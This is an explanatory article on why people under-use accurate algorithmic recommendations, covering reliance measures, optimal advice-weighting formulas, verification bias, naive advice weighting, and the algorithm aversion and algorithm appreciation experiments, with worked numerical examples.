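# Why people under-use accurate algorithmic recommendations: trust, accuracy and explanations

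## What it means to under-use an accurate model

A person under-uses a model when their decisions, taken over many cases, would be more accurate if they followed its recommendations more. The model can be anything from a formula with three inputs to a large neural network, as long as it produces a prediction or a proposed decision and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a bank employee sees a credit score and then grants or refuses the loan, or a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis and then records a diagnosis, which may be the same one.

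Psychologists study this situation with a set-up called a judge–advisor system. The participant judges a case alone, then sees a recommendation, then gives a final answer. That answer may repeat the first judgement, adopt the recommendation or, if it is a number, fall between the two. Psychologists first used the set-up to study advice between people. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) dates the surge of experiments with an AI system as the adviser to around 2020.

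The worry about under-use is much older. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing clinicians, who combine what they know about a person in their heads, with statistical methods, which combine it by a fixed rule. Meehl found about twenty studies that had compared the two in predicting outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. It was also far cheaper, yet clinics and parole boards mostly did not hand their routine predictions over to it. In 1986 Meehl attributed this partly to ignorance of the findings, fear of losing work and a feeling that formulas dehumanise patients. These were an insider's guesses, which much of the later research was designed to replace with measurements.

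The gap in accuracy between algorithms and doctors can now be very wide. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, and teams of specialists, which were not tested, would be harder to beat. The physicians also did not see the system's diagnoses, so the comparison measures how much a doctor could gain from its advice. If the 83% and the 36% held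 on the same hundred cases, the system would be right and the doctor wrong in at least 47 of them, and in each of those the doctor could reject a correct diagnosis.

### Four outcomes

When a person and a model first disagree and one of them is right, the case can end in four ways. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how skewed models affect the people they advise, uses the same scheme, but with the term "incorrect self-reliance" in place of the table's "under-reliance."

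| | Person adopts the recommendation | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct reliance on the model | Under-reliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, and over-reliance means accepting a wrong one. Older research on automation calls the corresponding failures "disuse" and "misuse", terms that Ibrahim and colleagues trace to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. All four terms describe behavior without implying a motive. Algorithm aversion, a tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, is one of several possible causes of under-use.

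For example, suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, the model is right on 80 and the user, working alone, is right on 60. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10, so only the model is right on 30 and only the user is right on 10. After seeing the recommendations, the user switches to the model's answer in 15 of the 30 cases where only the model is right, and in 3 of the 10 where only the user was right. The user therefore keeps the right answer in 7 of those 10 and finishes with 50 + 15 + 7 = 72 correct answers.

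The model helped the user, whose score rose from 60 to 72. But the user under-used it, because accepting every recommendation without reading the cases would have scored 80. A user who could perfectly tell good recommendations from bad ones would have scored 90. The same user rejected 15 correct recommendations, which is under-use, and accepted 3 wrong ones, which is over-reliance. Trying to reduce under-use by raising acceptance across the board is therefore likely to increase over-reliance.

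### When a rejection is not a mistake

Each of those 15 rejections counts as under-reliance, because the definition depends only on who turned out to be right. The user could not know that at the time, and may have had a good reason to disagree. In the classic example, from Meehl's book, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person who then learned that the professor had just broken his leg would reject the prediction, because the equation has no input for broken legs.

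Suppose the professor has himself carried to the cinema despite his broken leg. Overriding the equation was still the right decision, but an experimenter would record it as under-reliance. The problem is users who find exceptions like the broken leg too often, which a single case can't reveal. Detecting it requires comparing, over many cases, the accuracy gained by overriding with the accuracy lost. Under-use therefore needs more evidence than under-reliance, because it is a claim about a person's policy and not just one decision.

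Whether a policy of selective overriding can pay at all depends on the model's errors. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the user should always follow the model when it is the more accurate of the two and never when it is the less accurate. They cite an example from earlier work on automation: a machine that is right 99% of the time beside a person who is right half the time. Case-by-case judgement has nothing to add there. If some errors are systematic, a user may learn to spot them, and the pair can then do better than either alone. Most arguments about whether professionals are right to override a model are at bottom arguments about which kind of error the model makes, and about how good the professionals are at spotting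 the systematic kind. (How far a given user should move towards a given model is a question with a mathematical benchmark of its own.)

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates a second weakness of grading by outcomes with two imaginary users, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 possible classes. Both accept every correct recommendation and reject every wrong one, so both have near-perfect reliance. Yet Avery's expected accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%. The difference can only come from what they do after a rejection, because knowing that the model is wrong does not tell them which of the other classes is right. The paper concludes that researchers would do better to judge the person and model together by their overall accuracy. This is sound advice for studying under-use, provided researchers also report the accuracy of the person alone and the model alone. Otherwise, readers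 can't tell whether a joint accuracy of 72% is better than either would achieve alone or worse than the model's own accuracy.

### The measures and their blind spots

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's. The user with the 100 cases ends up agreeing with the model on 78, but this overstates their reliance on it. The two agreed from the start on 60 of those cases, so a user who never looked at the recommendations would have scored 60%. Schemmer and colleagues object to the measure because it does not distinguish people who changed their answer to match the model from people who already agreed with it. Comparing agreement rates between experiments is also unreliable, since easier cases raise the rate even when people treat advice the same way.

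The switch rate removes the overlap. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define it as the number of decisions in which the user switched to the model's answer, divided by the number in which the two initially disagreed. In the example, this is 18 out of 40, or 45%. But the rate ignores who was right. A second user might switch in only 8 of the 30 cases where the model was right and in all 10 where it was wrong. This user also has a switch rate of 45%, but finishes with 58 correct answers, fewer than with no model.

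Schemmer and colleagues therefore split the switch rate in two. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the user's first answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct. It is the share of those answers that the user changed to the correct one, here 15 of 30, or 50%. Relative self-reliance covers cases where the first answer was correct and the recommendation was wrong. It is the share of those answers that the user kept, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Of the common measures, this pair comes closest to showing under-reliance and over-reliance separately, but it uses only a small part of the data. A good model seldom gives wrong advice to a user who was right, so relative self-reliance may be based on only a few cases.

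The last three measures all require the user to give an answer before seeing the recommendation. Asking for that answer changes the situation, because someone who has just committed to an answer may be inclined to defend it. In ordinary work, the recommendation often arrives with the case, so nobody knows what the user would have decided without it.

For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

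weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate)

A user who first guesses 200, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 230 has moved 30 of a possible 100, which gives a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the recommendation, and it is unstable when the two are close, because a tiny adjustment can then produce a large weight. An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone went halfway, or that half the group adopted the recommendation fully and the other half ignored it. Most importantly, moving towards a bad recommendation raises the weight just as much as moving towards a good one.

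Reported trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure on a rating scale, while reliance is something a person does. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust the adviser at the bank but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A user can also trust a system in general but reject a particular recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, neither of which requires trust. A rise in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that people will reject fewer correct recommendations, and no evidence that they will reject the incorrect ones.

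All of these measures are hard to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot may argue for both options or refine its answer over twenty exchanges, leaving no single recommendation for the user to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining under-reliance by outcomes instead. A user under-relies on a chatbot when they don't rely on it and miss a goal that only reliance would have achieved. This definition suits open-ended work better, but the researcher must know what would have happened otherwise, which the older experiments could learn from the first answer.

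### How inconsistently studies measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed research published up to 2025. They sifted 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured, with behavioural data, whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. These split into three camps. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the recommendation with the final decision and ignores the first answer. Ten followed Schemmer and colleagues in counting only the cases of initial disagreement, the "appropriateness" view. Two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence did the user good or harm. The same event can receive quite different names:

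| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |

In the second row a user corrects a mistake with the model's help, and one school files this under over-reliance.

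The definitions also produce different numbers. On the traditional view, the user with the 100 cases has an over-reliance of 65%, having ended up wrong in 13 of the 20 cases where the model was wrong. On the appropriateness view, the figure is 3 of 10, or 30%. The formula in the review's own appendix divides those 3 cases by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 7.5%. The same three methods put under-reliance at 19%, 50% and 37.5%. The user's behaviour is the same throughout, so readers need to know what the researchers divided by to interpret a percentage of under-reliance.

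Raees and Papangelis also complain that the field attends to over-reliance and somewhat neglects under-reliance. Of the 22 studies, 13 report a measure called over-reliance and 8 report one called under-reliance. The imbalance is smaller when studies of relative AI reliance are included, because that measure also captures the rejection of correct advice, and 17 of the 22 studies then measure under-reliance in some form. A more serious limit is that 20 of the studies used novices, mostly crowd-workers, who are the people least likely to know a relevant fact that the model leaves out.

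### Transparent models and explanations

Designers who want people to use a good model more, or more wisely, often propose making the model transparent or explaining its recommendations. With a transparent model, users can see the whole rule. For example, if a formula for predicting hospital readmission adds two points for age over 75 and one for each earlier admission, a user can calculate the score by hand and see that it leaves out whether anyone is at home to look after the patient. An explanation gives reasons for a single recommendation, for instance by highlighting the words in a hotel review that led a classifier to label it fake.

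Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between global explanations, which describe a whole model, and local ones, which cover a single case. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a global explanation may simplify a model whose actual rule stays hidden. Both global and local explanations can also be wrong. Raees and Papangelis cite work on "imperfect" explanations, which give a faulty reason for a correct recommendation or a plausible reason for a wrong one.

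The two kinds of openness could reduce under-use in different ways. If the rule is visible, users can see beforehand what the model leaves out, and so when an override might be worthwhile. A local explanation gives them reasons to doubt or trust the recommendation in the current case, but even after seeing fifty of these explanations, they may still not know what the model leaves out.

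## How much advice a person should take, and why users may not find out

Whether a weight of advice of 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the user and the model each are, and on how often they make the same mistakes. In simple cases, experimenters can find the best weight with a short calculation and compare real users against it. But people at work rarely have the figures this calculation needs, and two formal accounts describe how they might keep under-using a good model for a long time.

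### The best weight for a numerical estimate

Suppose an estate agent and a pricing model each estimate what a house will sell for. Two assumptions make the problem easy. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out at zero over many houses. Their errors are also independent, so learning that the agent has guessed too high tells us nothing about the model's error. Write A for the agent's error variance (the average squared error), M for the model's, and w for the weight on the model. The final estimate then has an error variance of

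(1 − w)² × A + w² × M

Raising w shrinks the agent's contribution and enlarges the model's. The total is smallest where the two changes cancel, at (1 − w) × A = w × M, and solving for w gives

best weight on the model = A ÷ (A + M)

Choosing weights to minimise this variance goes back to a 1969 article by Bates and Granger on pairs of forecasts, which the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) treats as the field's founding work. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derived the same rule for the judge–advisor system in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. They point out that the best weight is never exactly 0 or 1, because even the weaker estimate should get a little weight as long as both parties make some errors.

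Say the agent's errors have a spread (a standard deviation) of 200,000 dollars and the model's a spread of 100,000. In units of ten billion, the variances are 4 and 1, so the best weight on the model is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the agent says 500,000 and the model says 600,000, the agent should settle on 580,000. Other weights do worse:

| Weight on the model | Error spread of the final estimate |
|---|---|
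| 0 (agent alone) | 200,000 |
| 0.3 | 143,000 |
| 0.5 | 112,000 |
| 0.6 | 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 89,000 |
| 1 (model alone) | 100,000 |

An agent who puts any weight between 0.6 and 1 on the model's number does better than the model alone, so the weight doesn't need to be exact. Below 0.6, the agent would do better to copy the model's number. An agent who stops at 0.3 still does a good deal better than one working alone, which may be why the habit feels reasonable. But 0.3 would be the best weight only if the model's errors were about one and a half times as large as the agent's, and they are half as large.

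The agent needs to know the two variances, or at least their ratio. Bednarik and Schultze worked out what happens when people get the ratio wrong. If our agent overrates their own relative accuracy threefold (in terms of variances), they give the model a weight of 0.57 and end with a spread of about 103,000. That is slightly worse than copying the model but much better than ignoring it, so a rough estimate of the ratio is usually good enough. A very short track record may not provide even a rough estimate. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) draws on earlier work by Claeskens and colleagues to explain that weights estimated from past errors often do worse than a plain average because uncertainty in the weights adds further error.

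Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The agent and the model may both look at floor area and recent sales nearby, and both miss the damp in the cellar. If C is the covariance of their errors (the correlation multiplied by the two spreads), the formula becomes

best weight on the model = (A − C) ÷ (A + M − 2C)

If the agent's and model's errors have a correlation of 0.25, the best weight on the model in the example rises from 0.8 to about 0.88. At 0.5 it reaches exactly 1, and the agent's estimate adds nothing. At 0.7 it is about 1.18, so the agent should go past the model's figure, to about 618,000. This is because when the two share most of their errors and the agent's are larger, an agent's estimate below the model's is a sign that the model's is too low as well. Shared errors shift weight to whichever party is more accurate, and if both are equally accurate the best weight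 stays at 0.5. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the general version for any number of forecasts, with a full table of variances and covariances in place of A, M and C.

A person who misses the overlap will therefore tend to give too little weight to a more accurate model. Radiologists appear to make this mistake, according to a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023).

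The formula also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. That is wrong for a hospital ordering blood, where running out is far worse than throwing some away. *Forecast combinations* explains that the best weights can change a great deal when one kind of error does more harm than the other and the errors are skewed. In such a job, a low weight of advice might be a sensible response to the unequal harms, and an experimenter who grades everyone by squared error would miss this.

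### The same problem with yes-or-no answers

Nobody can move 80% of the way from "benign" to "malignant". When the user and the model disagree about a yes-or-no question, the user must side with one of them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, derived a formula for the accuracy of the user's final answers. Let p be the user's accuracy alone and q the model's. Let H be the share of disagreements in which the user accepts the recommendation when it is right, and F the share in which they accept it when it is wrong. Then

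final accuracy = p × q + p × (1 − q) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × q × H

The first term covers cases that the user and the algorithm both get right, assuming that the user never changes an answer when the algorithm agrees with it. The middle term covers wrong recommendations that the user rejects, and the last covers right ones that correct the user's mistake.

Take a user who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 85% of the time. For H and F, take 34% and 20%, the averages that Berger and colleagues estimated across ten datasets. In 1,000 cases:

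| Before the advice | Cases | What the user does | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | Keeps the shared answer | 595 |
| Only the model right | 255 | Switches in 34% | 87 |
| Only the user right | 105 | Keeps own answer in 80% | 84 |
| Both wrong | 45 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

The user finishes with 766 correct answers, or about 77%, compared with 70% for the user alone and 85% for the model. The user disagrees with the model in 360 cases, and the model is right in 255 of those, or 71%. A user who knew this figure but nothing about the individual cases should follow the model every time, and would then score 85%.

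There are two ways to read the user's failure. Perhaps they can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, or perhaps they can tell to some extent but set the bar for accepting too high. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for judgements under uncertainty. Imagine that every conflicting recommendation strikes the user as more or less believable, and that the user accepts it if it clears a certain bar. Right recommendations are on average more believable than wrong ones. Discrimination, written d′, is the size of that difference in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the height of the bar above the midpoint between the two averages. In symbols, with z converting a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

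d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the user accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means that the user tends to reject advice whatever its quality, and a negative c means that they tend to accept it. The calculation assumes that believability varies as much among right recommendations as among wrong ones. For our user, z(34%) is −0.41 and z(20%) is −0.84. This gives a d′ of 0.43, which means that the user is slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, and a c of 0.63, which means that they strongly tend to reject advice.

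The formula also shows what would happen if either number changed:

| Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.63 (as in the example) | 77% |
| 0.43 | 0 (neutral) | 81% |
| 0.43 | −2.07 (the best possible) | 85% |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 83% |
| 1.5 | −0.59 (the best possible) | 89% |

With the user's current ability to spot the model's errors, the best policy is to accept almost every recommendation. This beats accepting all of them by only about 0.05 percentage points, so the user's ability to spot errors adds almost nothing. Even if that ability more than tripled, the user and model together would still score lower than the model alone if the user were no more willing to accept recommendations. Together they clearly beat the model only when the user becomes both much better at spotting errors and more willing to accept recommendations.

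However, Berger and colleagues show that a neutral bar is best when the user and the model are about equally accurate, and that accepting advice more readily can do harm when the user is more accurate. In the example, when the two disagree, the odds favour the model by 255 to 105, so the user should override it only on a clue that turns up at least 2.4 times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. The professor's broken leg easily passes that test, but a vague feeling that the model has missed something may not.

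The example multiplies 70% by 85% to find how often both are right, which assumes that their errors are independent. But the two often get the same difficult cases wrong. Suppose both are wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000 instead of 45, with each one's overall accuracy unchanged. Then they disagree in only 250 cases, and the model is right in 200 of those (80%). With the same H and F, the user now scores about 76%, and even a user who could tell right advice from wrong perfectly would score only 90%, down from 95.5%. Shared errors strengthen the case for following the more accurate party, as they do with numerical estimates.

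### A supervisor who sees only some of the outcomes

Both benchmarks depend on the model's accuracy relative to the user's. Experimenters know this relative accuracy because they have the correct answers. A doctor, loan officer or customs inspector has to learn it on the job, and their own decisions may determine which correct answers they see.

de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A doctor supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy, over an endless run of patients. The doctor knows how common the disease is and how good their own judgement is, but not whether the machine is better or worse than they are. They start with some probability that it is better. For each patient, they combine their own judgement with the recommendation and order a biopsy if the chance of disease is high enough. A biopsy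 reveals whether the machine was right, and the doctor then updates their belief about it by Bayes' rule. Without one, the truth stays hidden and the belief stays where it was. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

The doctor in this model does not dislike machines. When the two disagree, the doctor would always follow the machine if certain it was better, and always overrule it if certain it was worse. Because the stakes are high, the doctor also never orders a biopsy just to find out how good the machine is.

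An illustration with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease. A better machine would flag 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and a worse one 60% and 30%. The doctor alone would flag 75% and 20%, and thinks a biopsy worthwhile once the chance of disease reaches 10%. The machine is in fact the better kind. Over 1,000 patients it produces the following results, each of which would change the odds that it is better if the doctor learned of it:

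| What the machine does | Patients | Effect on the odds that it is better | Does a doctor who trusts it find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a sick patient | 90 | × 1.5 | Yes |
| Flags a healthy patient | 90 | × 0.33 | Yes |
| Clears a healthy patient | 810 | × 1.29 | No |
| Clears a sick patient | 10 | × 0.25 | No |

A doctor who trusts the machine orders biopsies only for the patients it flags. They see one false alarm for every success, and each such pair halves the odds that the machine is good. Most of the evidence in its favour comes from the healthy patients it correctly clears, 810 in every 1,000, but nobody checks them. Trust therefore falls until the doctor returns to their own judgement and orders biopsies for the patients they suspect, including many the machine had cleared. Of the 180 healthy patients per 1,000 whom the doctor would wrongly flag, the machine clears 162. The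 biopsies show that it was right about them, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again.

de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the machine is better and too few cases need action, the doctor's belief swings back and forth for ever. With the numbers above, "too few" means under about 23%. Above that share, the doctor eventually learns the truth. There is a mirror-image danger with an inferior machine. If enough cases need action (here, more than about 58%), the doctor may become permanently convinced that it is the better one. Loan officers could be closer to this second situation, since they see repayments only on the loans they grant and most borrowers repay. If so, the same mechanism that makes a doctor waver over a good diagnostic tool could leave a bank contented with a poor scoring model.

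One extension of the model adds distrust by having the doctor react to the machine's mistakes more strongly than Bayes' rule warrants. If the overreaction is severe enough, the doctor stops wavering and becomes certain that the machine is worse, even though it is better. Distrust can therefore make under-use permanent, but under-use can persist without it. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, presented the result as showing that people who systematically override an algorithm need not be averse to algorithms.

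The weakest assumption is that the doctor learns nothing from patients who never have a biopsy. In the illustration, the better machine flags 180 patients in 1,000, and the worse one would flag 330, so a doctor could work out which machine they had by counting the flags. De Véricourt and Gurkan acknowledge this in an appendix, where they prove that a doctor who draws the right inferences from unverified cases always learns the truth. Partial use of those cases is also enough if it exceeds a certain minimum. The endless wavering depends on people largely ignoring cases whose outcome they never see. That seems plausible for a busy clinic, but De Véricourt and Gurkan assume it, and their mathematics can't prove it.

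An experiment could test the theory by having two groups supervise the same machine on the same cases, with one group seeing every outcome and the other seeing outcomes only when they acted. If the theory is right, the first group should settle on following a better machine while the second keeps wavering. If both groups overrule it equally often after hundreds of cases, missing outcomes don't explain why they overrule it. It would also count against the theory if experienced supervisors rejected a better machine without ever wavering, unless there were separate signs that they overreacted to its mistakes. The experiment could also vary the share of cases that need action, since the wavering should disappear above the critical share.

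*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations. Participants received no explicit feedback, and the paper suggests that future studies compare feedback on the true answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both the participant's own first judgement and the AI's. This would help to separate people who misjudge the machine from people who misjudge themselves. De Véricourt and Gurkan rule out the second kind of error by assuming that the doctor knows their own accuracy. The paper also raises a more basic doubt about all these formulas, because people who get a qualitative recommendation from an opaque algorithm may not treat it as evidence of any definite strength.

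Existing experiments offer only indirect evidence. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that most had left out features that help people learn, such as showing the outcome after each case. There was tentative evidence that results were better when participants got feedback, which fits the idea that users need outcomes to learn from. But verification bias can't explain why participants who see no outcomes at all under-use a model, because they can't go through the doctor's cycle of rising and falling trust.

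Learning can be slow even with complete feedback. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) finds, through theory and experiment, that people may learn more efficiently how to use a model's advice when its stated confidence lines up with their own. Its analysis covers decisions whose outcome is always revealed. It leaves open how much this alignment would help someone like the doctor, who learns the truth only after acting, and describes that problem as significantly harder.

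### One weight for every case

A shop manager sees each day's sales whichever forecast they used, so missing outcomes are less of an obstacle. But managers may still misuse a good forecast because of what *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) calls naive advice weighting. The paper considers people who sometimes have useful information that the algorithm lacks. It hypothesizes that they take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and use the same weight every time, whether or not they have anything to add.

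Suppose a manager's final forecast is always halfway between the model's prediction and their own. On an ordinary Saturday, the model predicts sales of 100 units and the manager, who is a poor forecaster, predicts 80. Actual sales are 100, so the manager's final forecast of 90 is worse than the model's, which they should have left alone. The following Saturday there is a street festival, which will add 60 sales but isn't included in the model's data. The model again predicts 100. The manager starts from the same mistaken 80, adds 60 and predicts 140. The final forecast is therefore 120, but actual sales are 160, so this time the manager has followed the model too closely.

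No weighting could have fixed the second forecast, because a weighted average of 100 and 140 can't reach 160. The manager should have taken the model's 100 and added 60 for the festival. The manager's own forecast combines one valuable fact, the festival, with a poor estimate of everything the model handles better. Averaging the two forecasts counts only part of the festival's effect and includes some of the error from the manager's poor estimate.

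This shows a limit of the 0.8 weight in the estate agent's case. A single weight is best when the houses are similar and the agent can't tell which of their own estimates are especially good. An agent who knows that a motorway will soon open behind a particular house should drop the formula for that house. An average weight of advice can also look sensible in an experiment whose participants trust the model too little on ordinary cases and too much on unusual ones.

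Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested the hypothesis online by asking participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. Participants tended to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told users which features the algorithm took into account, and this cut the error by 25%. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and towards using their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut the error by 34%.

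Of the three experiments, the third gives the strongest evidence for the theory because it targets the averaging itself. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a similar remedy, which is to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast, given what only they know, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves that, because people's forecasts contain random error, feeding this adjustment back into the algorithm leads to more accurate predictions. The shop manager would report "plus 60", and their bad guess about ordinary Saturdays would not affect the forecast.

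Naive advice weighting is easier to refute than verification bias because it makes a prediction about every forecast. An experimenter can choose which cases come with private information and how valuable it is, then calculate the weight people put on the algorithm in each kind of case. The hypothesis fails if people put much less weight on the algorithm when they have important private information and nearly full weight on it otherwise. Frequent forecasts outside the range between the two predictions, such as 160 in the festival case, would also count against it.

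The hypothesis does not explain why people choose the constant weight they use. A manager who gave the model a weight of 0.95 would do little harm on ordinary Saturdays, and nearly all the harm would come from following the model on festival days. Persistent under-use requires a weight that is too low and stays too low. Verification bias could keep it low in jobs where people don't see outcomes, but a manager with a year of sales figures could in principle correct it. This feedback might raise the weight to a better average, but the manager would still get festival days wrong until they stopped applying the same weight to every day.

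## Experiments comparing advice from algorithms with advice from people

A doctor who hesitates to rely on an accurate algorithm and a manager who averages all the available forecasts both under-use a model without disliking it. Many psychologists suspect that people also dislike algorithms as such. To test this, researchers need to compare how people use advice from an algorithm and from a person, while controlling what participants know about each. The two best-known sets of such experiments seem to contradict each other. One popularized the term "algorithm aversion", and "algorithm appreciation" is the term used in response to it in the other.

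### Watching a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of business school admissions officers. They read short files on real past students, with details such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted each student's percentile in a ranking of later success. They also learned that the admissions office had a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same information.

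In an unpaid first stage, a quarter of participants made their own forecasts for 15 students, a quarter saw only the model's forecasts, and a quarter did both. All three groups saw the true result after each student. The remaining quarter skipped this stage. Everyone then moved on to ten more students. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

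In the paid stage, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 22 percentiles and the participants' by 27. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. Calculated from the published test statistics, the share who chose the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both the model and themselves forecast than among people who had never seen the model perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

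Two further studies, run online with 410 and 1,036 participants, instead asked people to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants were paid for one forecast, earning a dollar for a perfect answer and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Their errors were nearly twice the model's, a much wider gap than in the admissions task. The same calculation still gives drops of roughly 13 and 15 points. In another study, again at the business school, participants chose between the model and a different participant, and the drop was roughly 24 points. Attachment to one's own forecasts therefore can't be the whole explanation.

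Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these participants and still found that they chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, but not in the smaller airline study (p = 0.11).

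People's beliefs about the model help to explain this. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched both forecasters expected 16. The model managed 6, so some loss of confidence was justified. But experience also made estimates of the model's average error, which was about 4.4 ranks, less accurate. Participants without experience estimated 5.1, and those who had seen both forecasters estimated 6.5. The second group estimated their own average error at 8.3, which was almost exactly right. On average, they still thought the model was more accurate than they were, but by less than half the real margin.

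Confidence did not fully account for the choices. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. People seem to have needed to be clearly more confident in the model before they would choose it.

Seeing ten or fifteen outcomes, one at a time, made participants use the model less, which casts doubt on the hope that users will stop under-using a good model once they can see outcomes. A longer record, or a summary of the average errors, might have a different effect. Participants also had to choose a single source for all ten forecasts, and neither option was ideal. If the model's errors and the human errors in the admissions task were independent and unbiased, the best weighted average would put about 0.6 on the model. Someone who refused to let the model make all ten forecasts might have been willing to move 60% of the way towards each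 of its forecasts.

### The same number under another label

In these studies, the model differed in accuracy from the person it was compared with, who was either the participant or another participant. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) removed that difference by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds attributed to either an algorithm or the average of earlier participants, and guessed again. Both labels were true, because the estimate was an average of 415 earlier guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. The estimate was also very close to the true weight of 164 pounds.

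Participants moved further towards the number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The same happened when they predicted the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date:

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
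| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Body weight, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the last of these experiments, another 52 participants could choose their adviser, and 39 chose the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. The researchers expected participants to give human advice about 0.14 more weight, but participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice.

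The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and told 403 people about the model without showing them how well it had performed. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the model, compared with 66% when it was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model, but participants trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's.

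The preference for algorithmic advice also weakened with professional experience. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online participants. One question used the photograph again, and the other three asked for the probability of events such as Britain triggering its exit from the EU by a certain date. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when both groups received algorithmic advice.

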